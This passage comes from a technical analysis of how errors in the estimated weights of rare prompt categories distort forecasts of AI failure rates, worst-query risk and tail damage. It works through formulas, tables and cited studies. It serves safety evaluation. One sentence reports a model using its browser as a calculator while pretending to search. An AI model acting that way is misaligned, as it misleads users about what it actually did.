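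The next table varies the true weight and keeps Example A's failure rates, which are 1 in 1,000 for the rare category and 1 in a billion for the rest.

| True weight | Expected failures per billion prompts | Effect of a weight 10% too high | Effect of a weight 0.1 percentage points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | none | multiplies the estimate by 1,001 |
| 0.0001% | about 2 | adds 5% | multiplies it by 501 |
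| 0.001% | about 11 | adds 9.1% | multiplies it by 92 |
| 0.01% | about 101 | adds 9.9% | multiplies it by 10.9 |
| 0.1% | about 1,001 | adds 9.99% | multiplies it by 2 |
| 0.2% | about 2,001 | adds 9.995% | multiplies it by 1.5 |

In the table, a fixed relative error matters slightly more as the weight grows, while a fixed percentage-point error matters much less.

An evaluator who mistakes a true weight of 0.1% for 0.2% doubles the estimate from 1,001 failures to 2,001. Mistaking 0.0001% for 0.1% multiplies the estimate by about 500. Mistaking 0.1% for zero, perhaps because no such prompt turned up in a small sample, divides it by about 1,000. All three errors are about a tenth of a percentage point, and the first and last start from the same true weight and differ only in direction.

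The formula also applies to real differences between groups of users. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that users can have different probabilities of seeing a failure, and that a test mix unlike the real one can bias an estimate. If 0.1% of the prompts from one company's staff fall in the rare category in Example A, and 0.0001% of those from another's do, the first company will see about 500 times as many failures per prompt from the same model.

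For the estimate to be at least ten times too high, the last term of the first formula has to reach 9. Solving for d gives

d ≥ 9w + 9/(R − 1)

To inflate an estimate tenfold, the error d must therefore be at least nine times the true weight, and R must be large enough to keep the second term small. In Example A, d must be at least 0.0909 percentage points. An error of half a percentage point can cause tenfold inflation only if the true weight is below about 0.056% and R is above about 1,800.

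The estimate is at least ten times too low when the evaluator underestimates the category's weight by at least 0.9w + 0.9/(R − 1). The underestimate cannot exceed w itself, so this is possible only when w is at least 9/(R − 1), which means that the category truly supplies about 90% of the failures or more.

Whether the weight is too high or too low, the average failure rate must lie between the failure rates of the two groups. An error in the weight therefore can't change the estimate by more than a factor of R, the ratio of the higher rate to the lower. If a category has five times the failure rate of the rest, an error in its weight can change the estimate by at most a factor of five.

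### How far apart the failure rates are in practice

Measurements of common failures often fall in this safe range. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a system in which three language models read a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page and vote on the answer. They sort substances into those with one hazard statement and those with several. Their upper estimates of the failure rate are 3.4% for the first group and 6.9% for the second, so R is only about 2. They first assume that single-statement substances make up 20% of requests, then let this weight range from 5% to 35%. The range for the overall failure rate widens from roughly 3.6–6.2% to 2.9–6.7%. A 15-percentage-point error in the weight therefore changes the upper figure by less than a tenth of its value, and they conclude that they need better evidence about the models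 more than about usage.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the same uncertainty in the weights can matter for one model and not for another. It varies the mix of two sets of test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has similar, high accuracy on both, so the mix makes little difference. GPT-4o answers 91% correctly in one set and 55% in the other, which gives a rate ratio of 5 for wrong answers. With a plain weighted average, moving the harder set's weight from 10% to 90% raises the share of wrong answers from about 13% to 41%. This change of 80 percentage points has a smaller proportional effect than misreading a weight of 0.01% as 0.1% in Example A.

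Williams and colleagues used real traffic to isolate the effect of changing usage. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, under the same simulated conditions. If changing usage had been the only source of error, their largest forecasting error across 20 kinds of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. Their largest actual error was a factor of 21, for a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and they attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. But these behaviors were common enough to count. A shift in the weight of a tiny, very dangerous category could change the rate of catastrophic failure a thousandfold without showing up in such a comparison.

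Much larger rate ratios are plausible for catastrophic behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another model to reword each harmful request 25 times, keeping its meaning and without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewrite, a ratio of about two million. Averages over whole categories would probably be closer together, because this compares single prompts and one was selected as the worst of 25. But both prompts ask for something harmful, while the ordinary group includes requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets, which should be far less likely to produce instructions for a weapon than a direct request for them. A ratio in the thousands or millions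 therefore seems possible, but these data don't establish one for any prompt category.

Software engineers call the set of weights an operational profile, and they have disagreed for decades about how much errors in it matter. *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy* (Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella, 1996) used a program whose faults were known in advance. For different profiles, it compared the program's true reliability with forecasts from models that extrapolate from failures during testing. Errors in the profile did not heavily affect the forecasts, though this depended on how accurately the software had been tested. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates* (Chen, Mathur and Rego) represented programs as randomly generated graphs and found that errors in the estimates grow nonlinearly with errors in the profile.

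The weighted average changes linearly with an error in one weight, so it can't explain Chen and colleagues' result on its own. A likely explanation is that a wrong profile also changes which faults testers encounter, which distorts the failure rates as well as the weights. The formulas above treat the category failure rates as known. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* instead derives a confidence bound for a system that receives one mix of demands in testing and another in use.

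### Can a fraction of a percent change the estimate by orders of magnitude?

The worry about rare categories is easy to turn into an alarming argument:

1. The aggregate rate is a weighted average of category failure rates.
2. One rare category is so much more dangerous than the rest that it supplies nearly all the expected failures.
3. The estimate is therefore almost proportional to that category's weight.
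4. The weight could easily be wrong by a fraction of a percent.
5. So the estimate could easily be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The average failure rate is exactly the weighted average of the categories' failure rates. A single category can account for almost all of that average, though whether one does is an empirical question. If one does, the elasticity of the average with respect to that category's weight is close to 1, so the average changes nearly in proportion to the weight. The conclusion depends on what "a fraction of a percent" means.

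If the error is relative, the argument fails because the estimate is nearly proportional to the weight. An error of half a percent in the weight changes the estimate by about half a percent, even if the category supplies every failure.

If a small error means a fraction of a percentage point, the conclusion can be true, but it needs a different premise. To inflate the estimated failure rate many times over, an overestimate has to be many times larger than the true weight and the break-even weight combined. The category doesn't have to cause most of the true failures. In Example A, a category with a true weight of 0.0001% causes only half of the failures, yet an estimated weight of 0.1% inflates the failure rate 500-fold. If the true weight is 0.1%, the category causes 99.9% of the failures, but an estimated weight of 0.2% only doubles the rate. Dominance matters for underestimates, because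 missing a category can remove only the failures it causes.

If a category is rare enough and dangerous enough, an error of a small fraction of a percentage point in its weight can change the estimated average failure rate by orders of magnitude, because the error is very large relative to the weight itself. For example, an evaluator whose method can't distinguish a weight of 0.1% from zero can't tell whether the average is 1,001 failures per billion prompts or one.

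The same error looks even smaller when stated relative to the ordinary group's weight. If the true split is 99.99% ordinary to 0.01% rare and the evaluator believes it is 99.9% to 0.1%, the ordinary group's weight is off by only 0.09%, but the estimate is about ten times too high. This gap does not contradict the limit on the elasticity, which restricts how strongly a rare category's weight can affect the average, but it is a reason to state errors relative to the rare weight.

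The absolute change in expected failures also matters, not just the ratio. In Example A, every additional 0.1 percentage points of true weight adds 1,000 expected failures per billion prompts, regardless of the starting point. A developer deciding how much harm to accept may care as much about going from 1,001 failures to 2,001 as about going from one to 1,001, although the first change roughly doubles the number of failures and the second multiplies it by about 1,000.

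### Several rare categories at once

Real deployments may have many dangerous categories, such as requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons and attacks on computer systems, and an evaluator could misjudge all their weights together. Write ŵₖ for the estimated weight of category k. Each term in the estimated average is the true term multiplied by ŵₖ/wₖ, and dividing the sum by p gives

estimated rate / true rate = Σ sₖ × (ŵₖ/wₖ)

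where sₖ is the true risk share of category k. The estimate is wrong by the average of the factors by which the individual weights are wrong, with each category counted according to its share of the failures. This holds for any set of errors as long as the estimated weights sum to 1 and none of the true weights is zero. It doesn't require the other weights to shrink in proportion.

The relative error in the estimated failure rate is a weighted average of the relative errors in the weights, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If every weight is within 10% of its true value, the estimated rate is too, no matter how many dangerous categories there are.

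Within that limit, much depends on whether the errors are correlated. Suppose ten categories each supply a tenth of the failures, and each weight has a typical relative error (a standard deviation) of σ. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the relative error of the total has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + 9ρ)/10)

With σ at 50%, the total has a typical error of 16% if the errors are independent, 37% if their correlation is 0.5, and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. A classifier that misses half of all dangerous prompts, whatever their subject, would produce perfectly correlated errors and halve the estimate. Dividing the dangerous prompts into finer categories would not reduce this error.

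Errors can also offset each other when an evaluator puts a prompt in the wrong category, because one category gains the weight that another loses. If the weight moved is d, the average failure rate changes by d times the difference between the two categories' failure rates, so it doesn't change if those rates are equal.

Classification errors can change the estimate greatly when a large, mildly dangerous category borders a small, very dangerous one. Suppose Example A also has a neighboring category with a weight of 0.1%, taken from the ordinary group, and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. This category contributes 10 failures per billion prompts, bringing the total to about 111. Now suppose a classifier labels 90% of the neighbor's prompts correctly but assigns the other 10% to the original rare category. The neighbor's weight falls from 0.1% to 0.09%, while the original category's weight doubles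 from 0.01% to 0.02%. The estimate rises to about 210 failures per billion, nearly double the correct total.

### The rare-event sensitivity index

The elasticity is a special case of a more general measure. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, study how the probability of a rare event A changes with a parameter θ of the model that produces it. Their sensitivity index is the derivative of the logarithm of the probability:

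S = d log P(A)/dθ = (dP(A)/dθ) / P(A)

Let A be a catastrophic failure and θ the weight of category j, with the other weights adjusting in proportion. The index is then (pⱼ − pᵣₑₛₜ)/p, and multiplying it by w gives the elasticity. In Example A, the index is about 9,900 but the elasticity is 0.99, because the index measures the proportional change in the failure rate per whole unit of weight, and the category's weight is only 0.0001.

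Dupuis and colleagues also express the index as an average over the outcomes in which the rare event occurs. The quantity averaged is the score function, which is the derivative of the logarithm of each outcome's probability. (It has nothing to do with the elicitation score.) For a prompt in category j, the probability is proportional to w, so the score is 1/w. For any other prompt it is −1/(1 − w). A fraction s of failures come from category j, so the average over failures is

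S = s/w − (1 − s)/(1 − w)

Multiplying by w gives (s − w)/(1 − w) again, without using any failure rates. A developer with a fair sample of past incidents could estimate the elasticity from the fraction that came from the category. If 9 out of 10 incidents came from the category and its weight is tiny, the elasticity is about 0.9.

For problems where each evaluation of P(A) requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation, Dupuis and colleagues look for bounds on the index that hold at once for every event whose probability is above a chosen threshold. They show that the standard Cramér–Rao inequality, which bounds sensitivity using the variance of the score, is nearly useless for this because its bound grows as 1/√P(A) as the event becomes rarer. In Example A, it allows an elasticity of up to about 31. Their own bound uses the whole distribution of the score. If the score is bounded,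 their bound stops growing once the event is rare enough and then equals the largest value the score can take.

An event is "rare enough" for a prompt category with weight w if its aggregate rate is at most w, since it could then occur entirely within that category. The largest score is 1/w, so the elasticity is at most 1. The algebra gave the same limit, which confirms that the limit doesn't depend on how the model fails or what counts as a catastrophe.

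Dupuis and colleagues give a cruder limit, which they describe as trivial, for changes of any size. Switching from one probability model to another can't multiply an event's probability by more than it multiplies the probability of the single most affected outcome. For prompt categories, this means the estimated failure rate is never off by a larger factor than the least accurate weight. In Example A, reading 0.1% as 0.2% multiplies the weight by 2 and the estimated failure rate by 1.999, which is very close to the limit.

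## How forecasts of the worst prompts respond to an error in one weight

The elasticity of an average with respect to a rare category's weight can't exceed 1, but this limit doesn't apply to every forecast about extremes. It doesn't apply to Q(n), the elicitation score that only one prompt in n exceeds, because Q(n) is a quantile. Behavior frequency and the chance of at least one failure do come from averages, but an error in the weight can affect them very differently from how it affects the average failure rate.

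### Weight and traffic volume

At high enough elicitation scores, nearly all prompts come from the rare category. Let Sᵣ(ψ) be the share of the category's prompts with a score above ψ. The share of all deployment prompts above ψ is then about wSᵣ(ψ). Since Q(n) is the score at which this share equals 1/n,

Sᵣ(Q(n)) = 1/(nw)

The forecast depends on the number of prompts, n, and the weight, w, only through their product, nw, the expected number of rare-category prompts in the deployment. Overstating the weight tenfold therefore has the same effect on the forecast as overstating the category's traffic tenfold.

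In Example B, ordinary prompts have a tail slope of 8, and a rare category with a weight of 0.01% has a slope of 2. A deployment of 100 million prompts contains about 10,000 rare ones, and its worst prompt is about as dangerous as the worst of those 10,000. An evaluator who mistakenly sets the weight at 0.1% will forecast the worst of 100,000 rare prompts. That forecast would be correct for a deployment of a billion prompts.

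The whole distribution of the worst score also depends on n and w only through their product. The number of rare prompts above a high score ψ is approximately Poisson with mean nwSᵣ(ψ), so the chance that there are none is about e^(−nwSᵣ(ψ)). Uncertainty of a factor of ten in the weight therefore affects the forecast as much as the same uncertainty in the total traffic, when the other is known exactly.

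Schwarzer and Niekum trained an agent to cross a simulated grid, and about 0.15% of the grid layouts contained many traps. The expected number of these layouts is their share multiplied by the total number of layouts, so an evaluation set of 96 contained 0.15 on average, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three. If the share had been 0.015%, the deployment would have needed 19,200 layouts to contain about three.

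At lower scores, raising the weight no longer has the same effect as raising the traffic, because more traffic also brings more ordinary prompts. In Example B with 10,000 prompts, one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.0019. Raising the weight tenfold increases this level to 0.0045. If the traffic rises tenfold instead, the relevant level is the one that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds, which is 0.012. With 100 million prompts, either change raises the level from 0.82 to 0.94.

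Two sets of prompts can be very similar by overall measures and still produce different forecasts of the worst prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when evaluation and deployment prompts come from different distributions, the forecast error includes the gap between the distributions' quantiles at the scale of the deployment. They prove that this gap can become arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment, however close the distributions are by Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance. In Example B, adding the rare category changes the mean score by only 0.00004. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the direction of comparison, but from the scores without the category to the scores with it, the divergence is at most about 0.0001. Yet the gap in Q(n) is 2.3 at 100 million prompts and 5.8 at a trillion.

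### The sensitivity of the top score

Between these extremes, both groups contribute to the prompts above Q(n). Let πₖ be category k's share of those prompts and λₖ the slope of its tail at that score. If the weight of category j rises by a small relative amount ε, the number of prompts above the old level rises by a fraction πⱼε. The level then has to rise until only one prompt in n exceeds it again. Raising the level by δ removes a fraction λₖδ of category k's prompts, and therefore a fraction δΣπₖλₖ of the total. Equating the two fractions gives

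dQ(n)/d log wⱼ = πⱼ / Σ πₖλₖ

This leaves out the small reduction in the other weights. If those weights shrink in proportion to their size (proportional covariation), πⱼ is replaced by (πⱼ − wⱼ)/(1 − wⱼ). This makes almost no difference for a rare category with a substantial share of the dangerous prompts.

When the rare category supplies nearly all the prompts above the level, the sensitivity is 1/λᵣ, where λᵣ is the slope of the category's tail. A tenfold error in the weight then moves the score by (log 10)/λᵣ, which is 1.15 in Example B and would be 0.29 with a slope of 8. The top score is more sensitive to the weight when the tail is heavier because the level has to rise further to exclude the extra prompts.

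In Example B, the sensitivity is about 0.013 at 10,000 prompts and 0.5 at 100 million. Overstating the weight by 10% therefore changes the score by about 0.001 at 10,000 prompts and 0.05 at 100 million. A forecast can closely match the evaluation data even when the weight is wrong.

To express the sensitivity in terms of the elicitation probability q, note that log q = −e^(−ψ). The elasticity of the top prompt's elicitation probability is then

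(−log q) × πⱼ / Σ πₖλₖ

The elasticity can exceed 1. Suppose the rare category in Example B had a weight of 1%. One prompt in 726 would then have an elicitation probability above 0.001, and the elasticity of that threshold would be about 2.1. Overstating the weight by 10% would raise the threshold by about 23%. At the original weight of 0.01%, the elasticity peaks at only about 1.1, at roughly 560,000 prompts. It falls to 0.1 at 100 million prompts, where −log q is already small.

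Even so, a small relative error in the weight causes only a small relative change in the probability. At an elicitation probability of one in a million and a tail slope of 2, the elasticity can't exceed about 7, so a 0.5% error in the weight changes the probability by at most about 3.5%.

How large such changes look also depends on whether they are reported in orders of magnitude or as absolute differences in probability. In the misuse tests by Jones and colleagues, the error in worst-query risk averaged 1.7 orders of magnitude, but the average absolute errors were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were very small.

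### Example B at 100 million prompts

The next table keeps the tails in Example B and varies the rare category's weight. As in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, worst-query risk here means the elicitation probability that one prompt in 100 million exceeds.

| Weight of the rare category | Worst-query risk | Share of prompts that elicit the behavior more than half the time | Expected number of such prompts | Expected failures |
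|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0002 | 152 |
| 0.0001% | 0.18 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 | 153 |
| 0.001% | 0.53 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 157 |
| 0.01% | 0.82 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 | 202 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 119 | 648 |

If the category's true weight is 0.01%, leaving it out understates expected failures by about a quarter and worst-query risk by a factor of six. It also understates the frequency of prompts that usually elicit the behavior by a factor of about 59,000. Overstating the weight tenfold, at 0.1%, raises the estimated worst-query risk only from 0.82 to 0.94, but raises the estimated frequency of those prompts tenfold.

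Worst-query risk levels off because it is the highest elicitation probability of any single prompt, which can't exceed 1. Once a deployment contains one prompt that almost always elicits the behavior, more prompts like it hardly change the maximum. The underlying score keeps rising by 1.15 with every tenfold increase in the weight, but when the elicitation probability is already close to 1, these increases can hardly raise it.

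Behavior frequency counts every prompt above the threshold, so the hundredth dangerous prompt adds as much as the first. Its upper limit is also 1, but at one prompt in 8.4 million it is nearly seven orders of magnitude below that limit. Since ordinary prompts almost never pass the threshold, the frequency is nearly proportional to the rare category's weight.

Behavior frequency is a weighted average too, so its elasticity can't exceed 1. The factor of 59,000 comes from removing the entire category, while a half-percent relative error in the weight changes the frequency by only half a percent.

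An error in the score also affects the two measures differently. If a forecast puts the upper tail too low by δ, it understates behavior frequency by a factor of e^(λδ), where λ is the tail slope. An error of 1.15 therefore understates the frequency by a factor of 10 when the slope is 2 and by a factor of about 10,000 when the slope is 8. A lighter tail, which has a larger slope, makes the top score less sensitive to the weight but the frequency more sensitive to errors in the score.

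The worst prompt in an actual deployment will also differ from the forecast by chance. With a weight of 0.01%, its elicitation probability will be between 0.71 and 0.96 in nine deployments out of ten. A tenfold error in the weight changes the forecast from 0.82 to 0.94, and both values are within that range. A developer who observed only the worst prompt would therefore learn little about the weight. They would learn far more from the number of prompts above the threshold, since a deployment with 12 such prompts is easy to distinguish from one with 119.

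Eshra and colleagues similarly estimate how often a response uses more than a given amount of computing resources, under a fixed distribution of prompts. If most of those responses came from prompts in one rare category, their probability would be nearly proportional to that category's weight.

### How an error moves the crossover

The weight also determines how many prompts an evaluator must sample at random before the heavier tail becomes visible. The crossover is the score at which the two groups supply equal numbers of prompts above it. Write λₒ for the slope of the ordinary tail. When both tails start at the same score and w is small, the distance from that score to the crossover is

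log(1/w) / (λₒ − λᵣ)

The share of all prompts above the crossover is twice the rare category's contribution. The expected number of prompts needed to find one that high is therefore

n ≈ ½ × w^(−λₒ/(λₒ − λᵣ))

In Example B, the exponent is −4/3. A weight of 0.01% requires a sample of about 108,000 prompts, while a weight of 0.1% requires 5,000. Overstating the weight tenfold therefore understates the required sample by a factor of about 22. An evaluator who made this error and planned a random sample of 5,000 prompts would mostly see the ordinary tail.

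This required sample size always changes by a larger proportion than the weight does, and the effect grows rapidly as the two slopes get closer. In the next table, the ordinary slope is fixed at 8 and the weight at 0.01%.

| Slope of the rare tail | Exponent | Prompts needed to reach the crossover | Effect of overstating the weight twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.33 | 108,000 | sample 2.5 times too small |
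| 4 | −2 | 50 million | sample 4 times too small |
| 6 | −4 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | sample 16 times too small |
| 7 | −8 | 5 × 10³¹ | sample 256 times too small |

The larger exponents matter less in practice than their size suggests. With a rare slope of 6, a system that answers a billion prompts a day would take about 14,000 years to reach the crossover. At any realistic scale, the ordinary group would therefore supply nearly all of the most dangerous prompts, whether the rare group's weight was 0.01% or 0.02%. The weight matters most when the crossover falls between the number of prompts in the evaluation and the number in deployment.

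These numbers also depend on where the tails start. If every score in the rare category were higher by h, the share of its prompts above any given high score would be e^(λᵣh) times as large. At high scores, this has the same effect as multiplying the category's weight by that factor. In Example B, adding 0.35 to every rare score would have the same effect as doubling the weight.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a red team with a fixed computing budget should generate prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that each Sonnet prompt used as much of the budget as 10 to 100 Haiku prompts. In one case, Sonnet had the higher worst-query risk at the same number of prompts, and its risk rose faster as prompts were added, but ten times as many Haiku prompts still gave a higher worst-query risk. Their forecasts were right about the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared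 with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true difference was more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A source with a heavier tail won't necessarily produce the worse prompt within a given budget, and it is hard to forecast which source will, even when the evaluator controls the number of prompts.

### The chance of at least one failure

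A developer may care mainly about the aggregate risk, the chance that a deployment will produce any catastrophic failure. When the aggregate rate p is small, this chance is very nearly 1 − e^(−x), where x = Np is the expected number of failures among N prompts. Multiplying the derivative with respect to p by p and dividing by the chance itself gives an elasticity of

x / (eˣ − 1)

The elasticity with respect to the weight is this factor times the elasticity of the average rate. When x is small, the factor is close to 1, because the chance of seeing a failure rises almost in proportion to the expected number of failures. The factor falls to 0.58 when x is 1 and to less than 0.0005 when x is 10. By then at least one failure is almost certain, so raising the expected number barely changes the chance.

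The next table uses Example A, in which the rare category's true weight is 0.01%.

| Prompts in the deployment | Chance with the weight taken as 0 | Chance with the true weight | Chance with the weight taken as 0.1% | Elasticity at the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 9.6% | 63% | 0.94 |
| 10 million | 1% | 64% | over 99.99% | 0.57 |
| 100 million | 9.5% | over 99.99% | almost 100% | 0.0004 |

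The tiny elasticity in the last row applies only to small errors in the weight. An evaluator who leaves the category out of a forecast for 100 million prompts will estimate the chance of a failure at less than one in ten, although a failure is almost certain.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives an example with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. It approximates the daily chance of at least one harmful output as 1, but 1 is the expected number of harmful outputs per day. The chance is about 63%, because some days would have several harmful outputs and others none. The approximation works well only when the expected number is much smaller than 1.

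The same formula gives the chance that at least one prompt exceeds a threshold for elicitation probability. In Example B, with 100 million prompts and a threshold of one half, this chance is 0.02% without the rare category. It rises to 11% if the category has a weight of 0.0001%, 70% at 0.001%, and over 99.99% at 0.01%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to forecast this kind of chance, then checks the forecasts against the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable across the thresholds tested. But the researchers split the requests at random, so each topic had about the same weight in both parts, and the test didn't cover cases where evaluation and deployment weights differ.

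A developer can avoid the saturation by forecasting how many prompts the model can answer before the chance of failure reaches a chosen level. For a 50% chance, this number is about 0.69/p. In Example A, it is about 6.9 million prompts with the true weight, 690,000 if the evaluator puts the weight at 0.1%, and 690 million if the evaluator leaves the category out. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts in a related way during deployment, to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk.

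All these calculations assume that prompts arrive independently. If people repeatedly send a prompt that has caused a failure, failures will come in clusters. This can lower the chance of at least one failure even if the expected number stays the same.

### Damage without an upper limit

So far, each failure has counted once. But one failure might cause no lasting harm while another contributes to a disaster, and an evaluator may want to forecast the total damage. Damage isn't capped at 1, so an error in the weight can change an extreme forecast much more.

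Suppose the damage X from a failure has a power-law (Pareto) tail, so that P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α) for large x. A smaller tail index α means a heavier tail. The logarithm of the damage then has an exponential tail with slope α, so the sensitivity formula for elicitation scores also applies. If the rare category supplies the extreme damage, the logarithm of the extreme amount changes by 1/α for each unit change in log w, which means the amount has an elasticity of 1/α with respect to w.

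Banks use the same relationship for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, human error and failed systems. They have had to estimate value at risk, a high quantile of the total loss in a year. Under the Basel banking rules, this was usually the 99.9% quantile, which a bank's losses had an estimated one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding that year.

Böcker and Klüppelberg (2005), in *Operational VaR*, derive a simple formula for such a quantile. They model the number of losses separately from their sizes, which they assume are independent of that number and of one another. They also assume that the losses are subexponential, a class of heavy-tailed distributions in which a very large total usually comes from one very large loss. According to *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010), this class includes all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use. If m is the expected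 number of losses, then for very large x

P(total loss > x) ≈ m × P(single loss > x)

Setting the left side to 1 − κ, where κ is the confidence level, gives the single-loss approximation: value at risk is the amount that a single loss exceeds with probability (1 − κ)/m. For a Pareto tail, this amount is proportional to

(m/(1 − κ))^(1/α)

For AI failures, m is the expected number of catastrophic failures in the deployment. If the rare category supplies nearly all of them, m is nearly proportional to nw, and the extreme loss is proportional to (nw)^(1/α). Böcker and Klüppelberg obtain the same relationship with time in place of traffic, so value at risk over t years is about t^(1/α) times its one-year value. They also show that, at very high confidence levels, the expected number of losses matters but its variability does not. Clustering in the number of losses affects the chance of at least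 one loss, but it does not affect this approximation as long as the sizes remain independent.

The next table assumes that all the extreme damage comes from the rare category.

| Tail index α | Elasticity, 1/α | Effect of a weight 10% too high | Effect of a weight ten times too high | Average damage per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | adds 4.9% | multiplies the extreme loss by 3.2 | finite |
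| 1.7 | 0.59 | adds 5.8% | multiplies it by 3.9 | finite |
| 1 | 1 | adds 10% | multiplies it by 10 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | adds 15% | multiplies it by 27 | infinite |

Böcker and Klüppelberg cite estimates of α between about 0.7 and 1.7 from bank losses that the Basel Committee collected for 2001. These estimates show that such heavy tails can occur in practice, but we can't use them to determine the right index for damage caused by AI.

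Even with an index of 0.7, a half-percent relative error in the weight changes the extreme loss by only about 0.7%. The index would have to be about 0.002 for the same error to change the loss tenfold.

The single-loss approximation also holds only in the limit, and Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013) warn in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* that it can be inaccurate outside the extreme tail. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) finds that the approximation performs very badly in one example with 100 expected losses and a moderately heavy tail. The approximation becomes more accurate as the tail gets heavier, even when the mean is infinite. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) reports that the version the Basel Committee used for the 99.9% quantile differs slightly from the correct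 one for losses with a finite mean.

When α is above 1, the many smaller losses can be a substantial part of the total. Suppose there are 100 expected failures, each causing at least one unit of damage, and α = 1.7. The single-loss formula gives a 99.9% quantile of about 870 units, while the average total damage is about 240. A simple correction adds the average to the quantile. The quantile has an elasticity of 1/α, or 0.59, and the average has an elasticity of 1, so the elasticity of their sum is between 0.59 and 1. Ignoring the smaller losses would therefore understate how much the forecast responds to the weight.

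The elasticity of the extreme loss exceeds 1 only when α is below 1. The average damage per failure is then infinite, so the limit on the elasticity of a finite average doesn't apply. Real damage must have a maximum, which makes the average finite but heavily dependent on that maximum. When α is 0.7, raising a distant maximum tenfold doubles the average damage per failure. The average total still has an elasticity of at most 1 with respect to the weight, while extreme losses well below the maximum can have an elasticity of about 1.43.

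Combining many categories with much lighter tails can also produce a power law. Suppose damage within each category is exponentially distributed, but the mean differs between categories. If the reciprocal of that mean is also exponentially distributed, the combined damage has a Pareto tail with an index of 1 and an infinite mean. *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (Powers and Xu, 2025) gives this result for an insurer, but describes the mean rather than its reciprocal as exponentially distributed, which would make the overall mean finite. The paper's general theorem correctly states that the combined tail follows a power law if the distribution of category means falls off no faster than some power.

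The weights of the most damaging categories therefore determine both the height and the shape of the combined tail. If an evaluator understates all of them by the same factor, the estimated extreme loss changes according to the formula above. If the understatement is greater for more damaging categories, the estimated index α can also be wrong, and the error in the forecast will then grow with the size of the deployment.

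## How large weight errors are in practice

The size of a weight error depends on how the evaluator obtained the weight. Reading a random sample of conversations produces errors that are easy to calculate. Classifiers and records of past traffic cover far more conversations, but their errors are harder to detect and can be much larger.

### Counting cases in a random sample

Suppose an evaluator reads m randomly chosen prompts and finds k from the rare category, so the estimated weight is k/m. If the category is rare and the prompts are independent, the standard deviation of k is about the square root of its expected value, so the relative error in the weight is about 1/√k. The next table applies this to Example A, where the true weight is 0.01%.

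| Prompts read | Expected cases | Typical relative error | 95% interval for the weight if the evaluator finds exactly that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.00025% to 0.056% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.0048% to 0.018% |
| 1 million | 100 | 10% | 0.0081% to 0.012% |

With a single case, the upper end of the interval is more than 200 times the lower end. In Example A, weights in that range would give estimates from about 4 to 560 failures per billion prompts.

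If the evaluator finds no cases, the weight could still be well above zero. The chance of finding none in m prompts is (1 − w)ᵐ, or about e^(−mw), which falls to 5% when mw is about 3, so at 95% confidence the weight could be anything up to about 3/m. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An evaluator who reads 10,000 prompts and finds none from the rare category can rule out only weights above 0.03%. In Example A, that leaves a range from 1 to about 301 failures per billion. Finding none in a million prompts would narrow the range to 1 to 4.

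*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the side effects of medical treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects. If the people reading the prompts miss half of the cases, the upper limit doubles from 3/m to 6/m.

Recording the weight as zero would drop the category from the weighted average. Williams and colleagues avoid zeros in their failure rates by adding half a case to every count (Jeffreys smoothing), so the estimate for K cases among N items becomes (K + ½)/(N + 1). The same method would give an unseen category a weight of 0.005% after 10,000 prompts and 0.00005% after a million. These weights depend only on the sample size, so they don't measure how common the category is.

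### Classifying traffic automatically

Reading a million prompts by hand is expensive, so developers often use an automatic classifier, which may itself be a language model. Its sensitivity is the share of rare-category prompts that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other prompts that it flags by mistake. The apparent weight is then

apparent weight = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × false-positive rate

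Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the rare category in Example A and only 0.1% of other prompts. The apparent weight is 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.109%, which is 11 times the true weight of 0.01%. Only about one flagged prompt in 12 belongs to the category, because ordinary prompts outnumber rare ones by 9,999 to 1. If the category didn't exist, the apparent weight would still be 0.1%.

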